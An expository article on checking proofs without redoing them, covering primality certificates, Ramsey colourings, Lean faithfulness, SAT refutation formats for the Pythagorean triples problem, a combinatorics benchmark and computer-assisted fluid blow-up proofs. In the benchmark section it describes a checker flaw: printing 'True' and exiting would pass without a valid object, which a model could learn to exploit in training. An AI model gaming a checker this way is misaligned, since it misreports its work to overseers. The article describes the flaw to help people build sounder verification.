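# Verifying AI-generated mathematical proofs and existence claims without reconstructing them

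## What it takes to check a proof without redoing it

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions to a claim by steps that a reader can check. Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it. For instance, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying with a pencil for half an hour, but finding the two factors from the product alone takes much longer.

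The gap matters in practice now that AI systems write research mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results whose arguments came from an internal model (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*). AI systems can produce such proofs faster than specialists can read them, and some are meant to show that an object exists without giving an example. A reader who cannot reconstruct the argument needs another reason to accept the conclusion.

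In computer science terms, the *prover* finds the proof, and may be wrong or dishonest. The *verifier*, which may be a person, a small program or a trained model, decides whether to accept it, usually with far less computation than the prover used. The prover can make this easier by supplying a *certificate*, which is data that lets the verifier confirm the claim by a fixed procedure, without searching for the proof again. When the claim is that something exists, the simplest certificate is a *witness*, an explicit object that makes the claim true. For example, the factor 193,707,721 is a witness to the claim that the 21-digit number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

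A verifier's quality depends on two properties. *Completeness* means that it accepts true claims when the prover follows the procedure. The *soundness error* is the largest probability that it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. That last condition is demanding because it covers even a prover who has studied the verifier and chosen a claim to fool it. Checking claimed factors by multiplying them is perfectly complete and, barring arithmetic slips, has a soundness error of zero.

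### Existence with and without an object

The direct way to establish that something exists is to show a witness. A prover who has none can argue indirectly, by supposing that no such object exists and deriving something false. Or the prover can count, and show that the candidates that fail are too few to make up the whole collection, so that at least one must succeed. Arguments of these last two sorts often end in a *non-constructive existence proof*, which gives neither the object nor a usable way to find it. (In analysis the indirect step is often an appeal to compactness, which guarantees that a sequence of approximations has a limit point without identifying it.)

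A non-constructive existence proof can be easier to check than a specific object offered as a witness. It gives the verifier no object to test, only reasoning to follow, but that reasoning can be much shorter than the test would be. Both of the examples that follow are non-constructive, and both take a few lines of arithmetic to check. In the second, checking the proof that an object exists is far easier than checking any particular object.

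### Ninety-one is composite

By Fermat's little theorem, if p is a prime that does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. We can use this to show that 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself without finding one. Since 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, 2^12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, and so does 2^84 = (2^12)^7. Multiplying by 2^6 shows that 2^90 leaves remainder 64. If 91 were prime, that remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite.

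The certificate here is the number 2. The verifier raises it to the 90th power, keeping only remainders on division by 91, and checks whether the result is 1. This saves no work for 91, because the factors 7 and 13 are easy to find. It does save work for a number with several hundred digits, because repeated squaring needs only a few multiplications per binary digit, while the factors may be too hard for anyone to find. The check relies on Fermat's theorem, which had to be proved, but that proof covers all primes at once, so the verifier can accept it beforehand and use it for every number.

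Unlike base 2, base 3 does not show that 91 is composite. Since 3^6 = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, the power 3^90 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, just as it would if 91 were prime. In all, 36 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90 behave this way. For some composites, called Carmichael numbers, every base that shares no factor with the number behaves this way, so Fermat's theorem alone is a poor general test.

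Rabin's *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980) repaired the Fermat test with a second condition, which Gary Miller had considered earlier. The test halves n − 1 until an odd number m remains, raises the base to the power m, and then squares the result repeatedly until the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by n. For 91 and base 3, m is 45, and 3^45 leaves remainder 27. Squaring 27 gives 729, which leaves remainder 1. Since 27 is neither 1 nor 90, 91 is not prime. The calculation also yields a factor, because 91 divides 27² − 1 = 26 × 28 without dividing 26 or 28, and the greatest common divisor of 26 and 91 is 13.

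Rabin called any base that shows n is composite in one of these two ways a "witness to the compositeness of n". This usage is standard but looser than the one above. The base 2 is a certificate for 91, but only 7 and 13 are witnesses in the strict sense of objects that make the existence claim true.

### Passing a random test

Rabin proved that for every composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the bases below n show that n is composite. For 91, 72 of the 90 bases do. The bound is close to the best possible, since Rabin reports a share of 0.7513 for the Carmichael number 652,969,351 = 271 × 811 × 2,971.

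The Miller–Rabin test checks n against k randomly chosen bases. If n fails for any base, it is composite, and if it passes for all of them, the test outputs "prime". As a verifier for the claim "n is prime", the test has perfect completeness, because a prime passes for every base. Its soundness error is at most 4^-k, because a composite passes for each random base with probability at most one quarter. For 20 bases, this bound is a little under one in a trillion.

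Rabin interpreted the error bound as a claim about the procedure, which with 50 bases makes on average no more than one mistake in 2^100 applications. Passing the test does not prove that a number is prime. He thought it nonsense even to say that a number that passes with k bases is prime with probability at least 1 − 4^-k, since any given number is either prime or not.

Someone willing to assign probabilities to n can also estimate the chance that an n that passed is composite, but the estimate depends on how n was chosen. Near 2^250, about one number in 173 is prime. If a person draws a number there at random and it passes 20 bases, the chance that it is composite is below two in ten billion. If a dishonest prover submits only composites, very few will pass, but every one that passes will be composite. The soundness error is the same in both cases because it is a property of the verifier,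 so turning it into confidence in a particular claim requires some knowledge of where the claim came from.

The bound of one quarter per base also requires the verifier to draw the bases at random after the prover has committed to n. *Primality Testing Revisited*, which reports experience with Rabin's algorithm in the computer algebra system Axiom, gives the example of 56,897,193,526,942,024,370,326,972,321. This 29-digit number is the product of two 15-digit numbers, but every base in a certain fixed set yields the answer "probably prime". A prover who knew this number could pass it off as prime to any program that always used that set.

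For the same reason, a record of a passed test is weak evidence for anyone who did not run it. A prover who wanted to present 91 as prime could truthfully report that it passes the test with bases 9, 10, 12 and 16. A sceptical reader would have to choose new bases at random and run the test again. Base 2 shows that 91 is composite, and any reader can confirm this by repeating the calculation, however the prover found that base.

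In practice, the difference between proof and statistical evidence can be small. Rabin observed that with 30 bases the probability of error falls below 10^-18, which he thought small compared with the rate of machine errors in ordinary computation. That is probably good enough for someone who only needs a large prime, but mathematicians still ask for a proof when other theorems will depend on the result.

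### A colouring that nobody builds

Joining every pair of 100 points takes 4,950 lines. Each line can be coloured red or blue so that no ten points have all the lines among them in one colour. This follows from an argument that Paul Erdős published in 1947.

A fair coin toss decides whether each line is red or blue. Any ten given points have 45 lines among them. These are all red with probability 2^-45 and all blue with the same probability, so the group is single-coloured with probability 2^-44. There are C(100,10) = 17,310,309,456,440 ways to choose ten points out of 100, so the average number of single-coloured groups in a random colouring is C(100,10) × 2^-44, or about 0.98. If every colouring contained at least one such group, the average would be at least 1, so some colouring contains none.

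To check this, the verifier calculates one binomial coefficient and compares it with 2^44, which is 17,592,186,044,416. The coefficient is smaller, which completes the check. The proof doesn't need the coin, since Erdős's original version counts graphs directly. The conclusion is certain because the probability is part of the proof, whereas the Miller–Rabin test uses randomness in the verification itself and leaves some chance of error.

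The same method works for groups of any size. R(k) is the smallest number of points at which a single-coloured group of k becomes unavoidable. The survey *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) gives the classical bounds 2^(k/2) ≤ R(k) ≤ 4^k. Erdős (1957) described his lower bound as coming from a kind of existence proof, not from the construction of a graph.

In nearly eighty years, no explicit construction has matched the bound from Erdős's counting argument, which fits in a paragraph. Erdős offered $100 for an explicit family of graphs that would give a lower bound growing exponentially in k, as his argument does. Ihringer (2026), in *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers*, presents graphs in which a short calculation from the labels of two points determines whether a line joins them. These graphs do substantially better than the classical algebraic constructions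 but still fall short of what Erdős asked for.

A difficulty remains even when a good colouring is easy to find. With 100 points, the inequality holds only narrowly and guarantees only that about 1.6% of colourings work. With 80 points, there are 1,646,492,110,120 groups of ten, and the average number of single-coloured groups falls to about 0.09. At least 90% of all colourings then work, so tossing a coin to colour each line will very probably produce a good one. The proof is now constructive in a sense, because it provides a usable method for finding a colouring.

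But the recipe does not show whether a given colouring works. If a colouring fails, ten points serve as a short certificate of that, since a checker only has to look at the 45 lines between them. If it works, the obvious way to confirm it is to check all 1.6 trillion groups of ten points. A computer can do that, and a clever search would skip most of the groups, but the work grows quickly with the number of points.

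Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, gives some idea of how hard this is to avoid. In *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey*, Lauria, Pudlák and colleagues (2013) consider graphs on n points with no group of size c log n that is either fully joined or fully unjoined, where c is a constant. (Keeping the red lines of a two-colouring and erasing the blue ones gives a graph.) Brute force checks such a graph in about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. They prove that, for every such graph, the shortest proof of the property in resolution, a system with a single inference rule, has a length of the same order. The result also applies to most programs used in practice to solve logical formulas, because they in effect search for resolution proofs. Lauria and colleagues point out that without a suitable certificate, someone who receives such a graph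 has to verify it afresh or trust it blindly.

The theorem applies only when the logical formula names each point by a string of bits, a limitation its discoverers acknowledge. For the more natural formula, with a separate variable for each choice of point, they could prove the bound only for treelike resolution, in which a proof cannot reuse an intermediate result. *Clique Is Hard on Average for Regular Resolution* (2020) gives a related bound for certifying that a random graph has no k points all joined to one another. That bound covers several of the best algorithms used in practice to find such groups. Neither paper rules out a short certificate in a stronger proof system.

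Checking an explicit object can take more work than checking a proof that one exists, even though asking for the object sounds stricter. In this example, a person who received a colouring of 80 points would have much more to check than a person who received the inequality.

### Reading a thousand lines out of a million

Random testing works well on composite numbers, but checking random lines of an ordinary long proof works very badly. Suppose a proof has 1,000,000 lines, exactly one of which is false, and a verifier reads 1,000 lines at random and accepts the proof if they are all correct. The chance of reading the false line is 0.1%, so the verifier's soundness error is at least 99.9%. To reduce it to 5%, the verifier would have to read 950,000 lines.

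Twenty random bases were enough to expose a composite number because at least three in four bases reveal that it is composite. There is no similar guarantee that a large share of the lines in a bad proof will be wrong, because later lines can follow correctly from a single false one. Any statement follows by valid steps from 0 = 1, so a dishonest prover can write one false line in a million-line proof and make the other 999,999 valid.

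Checking only a sample of a proof becomes effective once the prover re-encodes the proof so that any error corrupts a large fraction of the text. The alternative is to have a machine check every line.

### Three questions behind the word "verified"

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, takes the second approach. Mathematicians or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as Lean code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference. When the kernel accepts a proof, people commonly say that the theorem has been verified. That word can cover three different questions, and the kernel's check settles only one of them.

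The kernel of a good proof assistant checks whether the derivation is valid, and its result is about as reliable as anything in mathematics. That result applies to the *formal statement*, meaning the theorem as written in Lean together with every definition it uses.

A formal proof can be valid without proving the intended claim, because the formal statement may mean something else. Suppose someone formalises "91 is composite" as "there are natural numbers a and b whose product is 91". Lean will accept a proof, since 1 × 91 = 91. But the statement doesn't exclude the factor 1, so it would also hold for 89 or any other prime, and proving it doesn't show that 91 is composite. The formalisation lacks *faithfulness*, which is agreement in meaning between a formal statement or proof and the informal one it is supposed to express. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026)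 notes that formal verification does not rule out errors of translation between the formal statement and the intended one. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a method for grading proofs with the help of Lean, lists typical translation errors: dropping an assumption, replacing one object with another, reversing an implication or weakening the claim.

Mechanical tools offer limited help here. The Lean comparator checks that a proof establishes a given statement as written, but *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that it does not compare that statement with the source. The same paper describes two newer efforts to fill this gap. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds an AI review of whether the formal statement fairly renders the informal one, though according to its policy this is not expert review. Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI agents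 are building, treats definitions formalised by AI as untrusted at first. They are supposed to earn trust through adversarial review and use in later results. Both efforts seem sensible, but they provide much less assurance than the kernel does.

Sienicki and Sienicki add a comparison between the theorem a manuscript states and the achievement its publicity describes. Even when a formal statement matches the published theorem exactly, the announcement can overstate the result.

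*Is the accompanying written proof correct?* An AI system may publish an article for people to read alongside a Lean file for the kernel to check, and the two need not contain the same argument. For example, the article might argue that 91 is composite because 3^90 leaves a remainder other than 1 when divided by 91, which the calculation above showed is false. The Lean file might instead prove the result from 7 × 13 = 91, with the factor 1 properly excluded. The kernel would then correctly accept the Lean proof, and the formal statement would faithfully express a true theorem, but the article's proof would still be wrong.

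*AIProver* (2026) presents a system for autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by AI. The system checks separately whether the formal statement is right and whether the Lean proof follows the written one. Each intermediate lemma of the written proof must appear in Lean with a matching statement, and the main proof must use it where the original does. The Lean proof must also follow the original method, so it may not replace a conceptual argument with a brute-force calculation or use a library result that is already the theorem. Without some such requirement, a mathematician who borrows the method from the article may be building on an argument that no machine has checked.

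## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem: a short witness and a 200-terabyte refutation

A colouring of 80 points is hard to check even when you have all of it. In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, checking a colouring takes about a second, but certifying that no slightly larger one exists is hard.

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two classes so that neither class contains a complete triple. Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. In 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet published such a splitting of the numbers from 1 to 7,664, the best partial result at the time. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, then proved that such a splitting exists for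 the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. Splitting all the positive whole numbers this way would also split the first 7,825, so it is impossible.

The witness is a list that assigns each number from 1 to 7,824 to one of two classes. A program checks it by confirming that each of the 9,465 triples in that range has members in both classes. Many lists pass this check. In one of them, 1,567 of the numbers that occur in triples could go into either class, so that solution alone gives 2^1567 different splittings.

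No such list exists for 7,825, and the number of candidates, 2^7825, has 2,356 digits. The last step of the impossibility argument is still short. Heule and colleagues found that every valid splitting of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in the same class as 2,520, and 625 and 7,800 in the other class. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot go in either class. The hard part is proving the claim about every valid splitting, for which they had only a computer search. They left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

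### From triples to clauses

The search used SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula has a variable for each number, true if the number is in the first class and false if it is in the second. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. Each triple yields two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" rules out putting all three in the second class, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅" rules out putting all three in the first. The 9,472 triples up to 7,825 yield 18,944 clauses, and a splitting exists exactly when some assignment of values satisfies all of them.

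Heule and colleagues simplified this formula before solving it. If a number occurs in only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, because the number can go in whichever class keeps the triple from being all in one class. Repeating this step removes 2,136 triples. Swapping the two classes of a valid splitting gives another valid splitting, so the solver can also assume that 2,520 is in the first class.

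They then divided the problem into a million cases, called *cubes*. Each cube fixes the values of between 12 and 49 variables. For each one, a solver proved that the formula has no solution with those values.

Choosing good cubes took more computing time than solving the cases. Hand-tuning the constants in the program that chose them cut the project's expected computing time from about 300,000 CPU hours to 35,000. A badly chosen cube only slows the prover, so verification doesn't depend on why these constants work. The verifier must still check that the cubes cover every possible assignment, which takes one more refutation, deriving a contradiction from the assumption that some assignment lies outside every cube. The complete proof therefore consists of the simplification steps and 1,000,001 refutations.

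### Checking a refutation one clause at a time

Here is a formula small enough to refute by hand:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A refutation is a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The verifier checks each new clause by *unit propagation*. It assumes every literal in the new clause is false and looks for an existing clause with all but one of its literals false. The remaining literal must then be true. The verifier repeats this step until some clause has only false literals. This contradiction shows the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

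For the four clauses above, the prover can offer "a" as clause 5. The verifier assumes a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false, so the verifier accepts clause 5. The prover next offers the empty clause as clause 6. It has no literals to assume false, so the verifier starts from the clauses it already has. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 makes b true, and then both literals of clause 4 are false. The verifier therefore accepts the empty clause, which proves that the formula has no solution.

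Suppose the prover submits the same refutation for only the first three clauses, which are all true when a and b are true. Clause 5 still passes. For clause 6, propagation makes a and b true but reaches no contradiction, so the verifier rejects the refutation.

DRAT, the format that SAT competitions require, records little more than the added clauses. (Researchers also set language models the task of writing DRAT proofs, which a later section covers.) With 1 for a, 2 for b, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 to end each clause, the refutation above has two lines:

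```
1 0
0
```

This is convenient for the solver but leaves the verifier to find the clauses that drive the propagation. In a large formula, one added clause can require thousands of propagation steps. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced the LRAT format, which lists those clauses in the order in which the verifier needs them:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
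5 d 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which has one literal, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as hints for checking it. The middle line deletes those two clauses, which the rest of the refutation doesn't need. The last line has no literals between its number and the first 0, so it adds the empty clause, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. Because the hints identify the clauses to use, the verifier no longer has to search for them. An unverified program can add the hints, because a wrong hint makes the check fail rather than letting a false clause pass.

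Both formats also allow a prover to add clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The assumption about 2,520 is one such clause. The rule that permits it is called "resolution asymmetric tautology", which supplies the last three letters of the formats' names. Suppose the new clause contains a literal x. For every existing clause that contains "not x", the verifier removes "not x", joins what remains to the new clause and checks the result by unit propagation. If all these checks succeed, the new clause is safe to add.

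For example, clauses 1 and 3 above, on their own, require b to be true but allow a to be true or false, so "a" does not follow from them. Only clause 3 contains "not a", and joining the rest of that clause to "a" gives "a or b", which is clause 1. The verifier can therefore add "a", which removes the solution where a is false and keeps the one where a is true.

### What the check cost

The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the cubes. They call it a certificate, but it is closer to instructions for making one, because the recipient must run a solver on every cube to regenerate the DRAT proof. The file does save the recipient the work of finding the cubes.

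The unverified program that checked the DRAT proof, drat-trim, was fairly simple but could have had bugs of its own. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, therefore wrote a checker in the proof assistant Coq. They proved that whenever it accepts, the formula has no solution, whatever the certificate contains. The checker reads GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT that has the hints but not the rule for clauses that do not follow. That makes the procedure so simple that an unverified version fits in 25 lines of Python. Another version, written in C, checked 280 refutations of competition problems in 14 minutes, whereas drat-trim took about 30 hours on the corresponding DRAT files. (The 14 minutes leave out the time that a modified drat-trim needed to work out the hints.)

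For the Pythagorean proof, the hints increased the size of the files from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, since it reads the proof as a stream and drops clauses when told to. It was slow, though:

| Work | CPU hours | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cubes | 21,900 | Heule and colleagues |
| Solving the cases | 13,200 | Heule and colleagues |
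| Regenerating the DRAT proof from the cubes | about 13,000 | Heule and colleagues |
| Checking it with drat-trim | about 16,000 | Heule and colleagues |
| Regenerating the proof for the verified check | 12,200 | Cruz-Filipe and colleagues |
| Adding the hints | 20,900 | Cruz-Filipe and colleagues |
| Checking it with the verified program | 62,600 | Cruz-Filipe and colleagues |

The two groups used different computers, so the comparison is rough, but regenerating and checking the proof with drat-trim took almost as much computation as finding it, and the verified check alone took nearly twice as much. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it, but here it did not. The benefit was that a person can accept the result without trusting the solvers or their tuning, and rely instead on a simple procedure with a machine-checked proof of soundness.

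For SAT problems in general, *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than solving the formula with CaDiCaL, a widely used solver. But probably no format makes every refutation short. A satisfiable formula always has a short certificate, its satisfying assignment, but most computer scientists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

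### Does the formula match the problem?

The verified check established that a certain formula has no solution. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues noted that this proves the theorem only if the formula encodes the problem correctly. The same question of faithfulness arises with a Lean statement, but here the problem is encoded as a list of clauses.

A 19-line C program, short enough to check by hand, generated the formula. A bug in it would affect the two halves of the theorem differently. If the program had missed a triple, the refutation would still stand, because adding clauses to a formula with no solution can't give it one, but the splitting of the numbers up to 7,824 might be wrong if nobody tested it on the missing triple. If the program had included a false triple, such as 3, 4 and 6, a splitting that satisfied the extra clauses would still be valid, but the refutation might depend on a condition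 that isn't part of the problem. Confirming that a² + b² = c² for each of the 9,472 triples in the formula would rule this out, and is far easier than checking the refutation itself.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017), in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, went further and stated the original problem in Coq. They defined the formula for every upper limit n and proved that a splitting of all the whole numbers would satisfy each one. They also proved in Coq that the simplification and the division into cubes are sound. The journal version, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), reports no error in the 2016 proof. It describes the original checker as unlikely to have accepted a bad proof, since the solver and the checker would both have needed similar flaws and different people had written them.

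Some steps must still be taken on trust. The formula for 7,825 is too large for Coq to compute, so Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp had Coq translate their definitions into OCaml programs and ran those instead. An argument outside Coq connects the steps, and it requires someone to confirm that the same formula and cubes went into each program. For speed, the translation of the checker also replaces Coq's whole numbers with the computer's built-in integers, a substitution that the Coq proof does not cover. These risks seem small, and much smaller than the risk of a bug in an unverified solver.

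### Checking objects that language models build

A program can check an object that a language model claims to have found, just as it could check Heule and colleagues' splitting. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built partly on this idea, with 100 combinatorics problems from mathematical olympiads. For 50 of them, the model must both write a proof and produce a specific object, such as a colouring, a graph or a tiling, in a prescribed format. A Python program written for that problem then tests the object without reading the proof.

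One of these problems concerns n² stations on a mountain, all at different heights. Two companies each run k cable cars, each of which goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars start at the same station or finish at the same station, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. The task is to find the smallest k that guarantees that some pair of stations is linked by both companies, possibly through several cars. The answer is n² − n + 1. For n = 33 there are 1,089 stations, and the benchmark task is to find an arrangement with 1,056 cars per company in which no pair of stations is linked by both.

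In the reference solution, company A connects each station to the next one up, except after every 33rd station, and company B connects each station to the one 33 places higher. A links only stations fewer than 33 places apart, and B links only stations a multiple of 33 places apart, so the two companies never link the same pair. A program can confirm this almost instantly.

The arrangement shows that 1,056 cars are too few, but proving that 1,057 are enough takes a separate argument. With 1,057 cars, each company's network consists of 32 chains. One of A's chains must contain at least 35 stations, and since B has only 32 chains, two of those stations must also share one of B's chains. Similarly, the splitting of the numbers up to 7,824 does not settle whether a splitting of the numbers up to 7,825 exists. Proving that none does took 200 terabytes, compared with a few lines for the cable cars.

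Passing the cable-car check also does not show that the model could have found the number 1,056, because the instructions give that number. A pass does not settle the problem for other values of n either.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models available in May 2026, with four attempts per problem. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each produced a valid object in 75% of attempts. On the 50 problems that asked only for a proof, Kimi scored 43.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4%. Building an object and writing a proof therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

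The score for a construction problem combines a grade for the proof with a check of the object. A language model grades the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, and if the object fails, a 7 becomes a 6 and a 6 becomes a 1. GPT-5.5 lost credit on a problem about filling an n × n board with numbers. Its proof relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" to provide a certain set of cells but didn't specify the pattern. The grader gave the proof a 6, and the score dropped to 1 because the model didn't produce a valid object. On another problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a complete proof but submitted an invalid object. The proof was still correct, so the reduction from 7 to 6 seems about right.

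The checking programs themselves could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare each program with the original problem, ran the program on a known good object and then had people review it. They give no error rate for these programs. Their manual audit, which accepted 45 of 50 sampled decisions, covered only the model that graded proofs. They left the programs out because the programs are deterministic, but a deterministic program with a missing condition will make the same mistake every time. Running a program on a known good object tests only completeness, and gives little evidence that the program would reject a bad one.

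The published cable-car checker has a weakness of this kind. It runs the submitted text as Python code, so that models can describe large objects with short expressions, and it accepts the object if the program prints "True". A submission that printed "True" itself and then ended the program would apparently pass without containing any cable cars. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any model did this, and the flaw probably had no effect on their results. It would matter if a developer used the same program to reward a model during training, because the model could then learn to exploit it.

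## Singularities in fluid equations: proving that an exact solution exists near a computed one

The programs in the last section tested finite objects, such as a colouring or a set of cable cars. A solution of a fluid equation has a value at every point in space and usually has no formula, so a prover cannot supply it as a witness. But a computer can find approximate solutions, and a finite calculation can sometimes prove that an exact solution lies within a stated distance of one of them. The method also works for a single number, where the calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

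### Trapping the square root of 2

The decimals of √2 never end or repeat, so nobody can write them all out. The following steps prove that f(x) = x² − 2 has a root near 1.4 without using prior knowledge of √2.

1. Take a guess, here 1.4. It can come from anywhere, because the later steps check it.
2. Bound the *residual*, the amount by which the guess fails the equation. Here f(1.4) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.
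3. Bound how f responds to small changes. The slope of f at 1.4 is 2.8, which suggests correcting a point x to T(x) = x − f(x)/2.8. This map leaves x where it is exactly when f(x) = 0. It moves 1.4 by 0.04/2.8, or about 0.0143. The slope of T is 1 − x/1.4, so within distance r of 1.4 the map multiplies the distance between two points by at most r/1.4.
4. Apply a fixed-point theorem. If T sends an interval into itself and shrinks all distances there by a fixed factor below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one point that T leaves in place.

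For r = 0.02, the factor is about 0.0143. The map moves the centre, 1.4, by 0.0143 and sends every other point of the interval to within 0.0003 of the centre's new position. Every point therefore stays within 0.02 of 1.4, so exactly one root lies in [1.38, 1.42].

At r = 0.01 the check fails, because T moves the centre by more than 0.01. At r = 1.38 it still passes, which shows that there is no other root between 0.02 and 2.78. It is therefore useful to try both a small r, to locate the root, and a large r, to rule out others nearby. The proof is also constructive, since applying T repeatedly gives √2 to any accuracy.

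This is a version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem. Newton's method repeats the correction, using a new slope each time, and Leonid Kantorovich extended the method from numbers to functions.

A small residual does not by itself prove that a solution exists. The equation x² + 0.0001 = 0 has no real solution, yet the guess 0 has a residual of only 0.0001, 400 times smaller than the one above. The slope at 0 is 0, so the correction cannot be computed. At the guess 0.01 the slope is 0.02, and the corresponding map shrinks distances only for r below 0.01. But the map moves the guess by 0.01, which takes it outside any such interval, so the check correctly fails.

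### Making the arithmetic safe

Computers round even simple numbers such as 1.4, which has no finite binary expansion, and a rounding error could make a false inequality appear true. Interval arithmetic avoids this by replacing each number with two endpoints that are certain to enclose it. Javier Gómez-Serrano's survey *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018) describes the idea and lists free software for it.

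*Smooth imploding solutions for 3D compressible fluids* (Buckmaster, Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano, 2022) gives the rules for adding and multiplying intervals. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends, so [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. The computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up.

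An interval can also cover infinitely many points at once. For every x in [1.38, 1.42], the rules put the slope 1 − x/1.4 between −0.0143 and 0.0143, a bound that testing a million sample points could not establish.

However, the bounds can be loose. A program that evaluates T(x) itself on [1.38, 1.42] gets [1.374, 1.455], which is too wide to show that T stays inside the interval, although the true values all lie between 1.414 and 1.415. This happens because the rules treat the two occurrences of x in the formula as if they could vary independently. The slope formula contains x only once, so it doesn't have this problem. Loose bounds can reduce completeness but don't affect soundness, since they can make the verifier reject a true claim but never accept a false one.

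### From numbers to functions

For a differential equation, the unknown is a function P, and the map becomes T(P) = P − A f(P), the form used in *Fourier-Taylor Parameterization of Unstable Manifolds for Parabolic Partial Differential Equations* (2016). The operator A has the same role as 1/2.8. It approximately reverses the *linearised* equation, which describes how f(P) responds to small changes in P. The certificate consists of the approximate solution, A and the distance r. The prover doesn't have to justify the choice of A, because a bad choice only makes the check fail.

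A computer can handle only finitely many of a function's infinitely many degrees of freedom, so someone has to prove a bound on the rest. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) uses rigorous numerics to prove that certain solutions exist, and defines the term as computation that accounts for every source of error, including rounding and discretisation.

The prover and the verifier can use different numerical methods. In *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation*, Hou, Wang and Yang (2025) computed their approximate solution with finite elements, which divide space into small pieces, and verified it with spectral methods, which use smooth functions over the whole domain.

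### Chen and Hou's proof of blow-up

Leonhard Euler introduced his equations for fluids without viscosity in 1757. Mathematicians still ask whether a smooth flow with finite energy can *blow up*, meaning that some quantity such as the velocity gradient becomes infinite in finite time. A simpler example of blow-up is a quantity u that grows at the rate u². One solution is u = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T.

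A computer can't store infinite values, but it can look for a *self-similar* solution, which keeps its shape while it grows taller and narrower:

u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−α) U(x/(T − t)^β)

The profile U is finite and does not change with time, so, as *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains, one can compute U instead of an infinite u.

Chen and Hou (2022), in *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations*, proved that blow-up occurs in a cylinder with a solid wall, for a flow that is symmetric about the axis and smooth at the start. They built on a simulation by Guo Luo and Hou that suggested a singularity at the wall. Near that point, the flow closely follows the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations:

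ω_t + u·∇ω = θ_x  
θ_t + u·∇θ = 0

Here ω is the vorticity (the local rate of rotation), θ is density or temperature, and the velocity u depends on ω. Subscripts denote derivatives. Chen and Hou rescaled these equations and solved them numerically until the solution almost stopped changing. This gave an approximate profile whose vorticity grows like 1/(T − t) while its width shrinks roughly like (T − t)^2.92.

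They did not then use a fixed-point theorem to find an exact profile. Instead they proved that a true solution that starts close to the approximate profile stays close to it. If E measures the distance between the two, a simplified version of their estimate is

dE/dt ≤ −λE + CE² + ε

where ε bounds the residual, λ is the rate at which small disturbances die out, and C bounds the nonlinear effects. The right-hand side is negative for some value of E exactly when 4Cε < λ². A solution that starts below that value can then never rise past it. The same inequality separates the two earlier examples. With C = 1, the guess 1.4 for √2 gives 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 against 2.8² = 7.84, while the guess 0.01 for the equation with no solution gives 0.0008 against 0.0004.

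Chen and Hou proved that E stays below 5 × 10⁻⁶, which keeps the rescaled vorticity within 0.001 of the profile for all rescaled time. Infinite rescaled time corresponds to a finite physical time, so the physical vorticity grows without limit as that time approaches.

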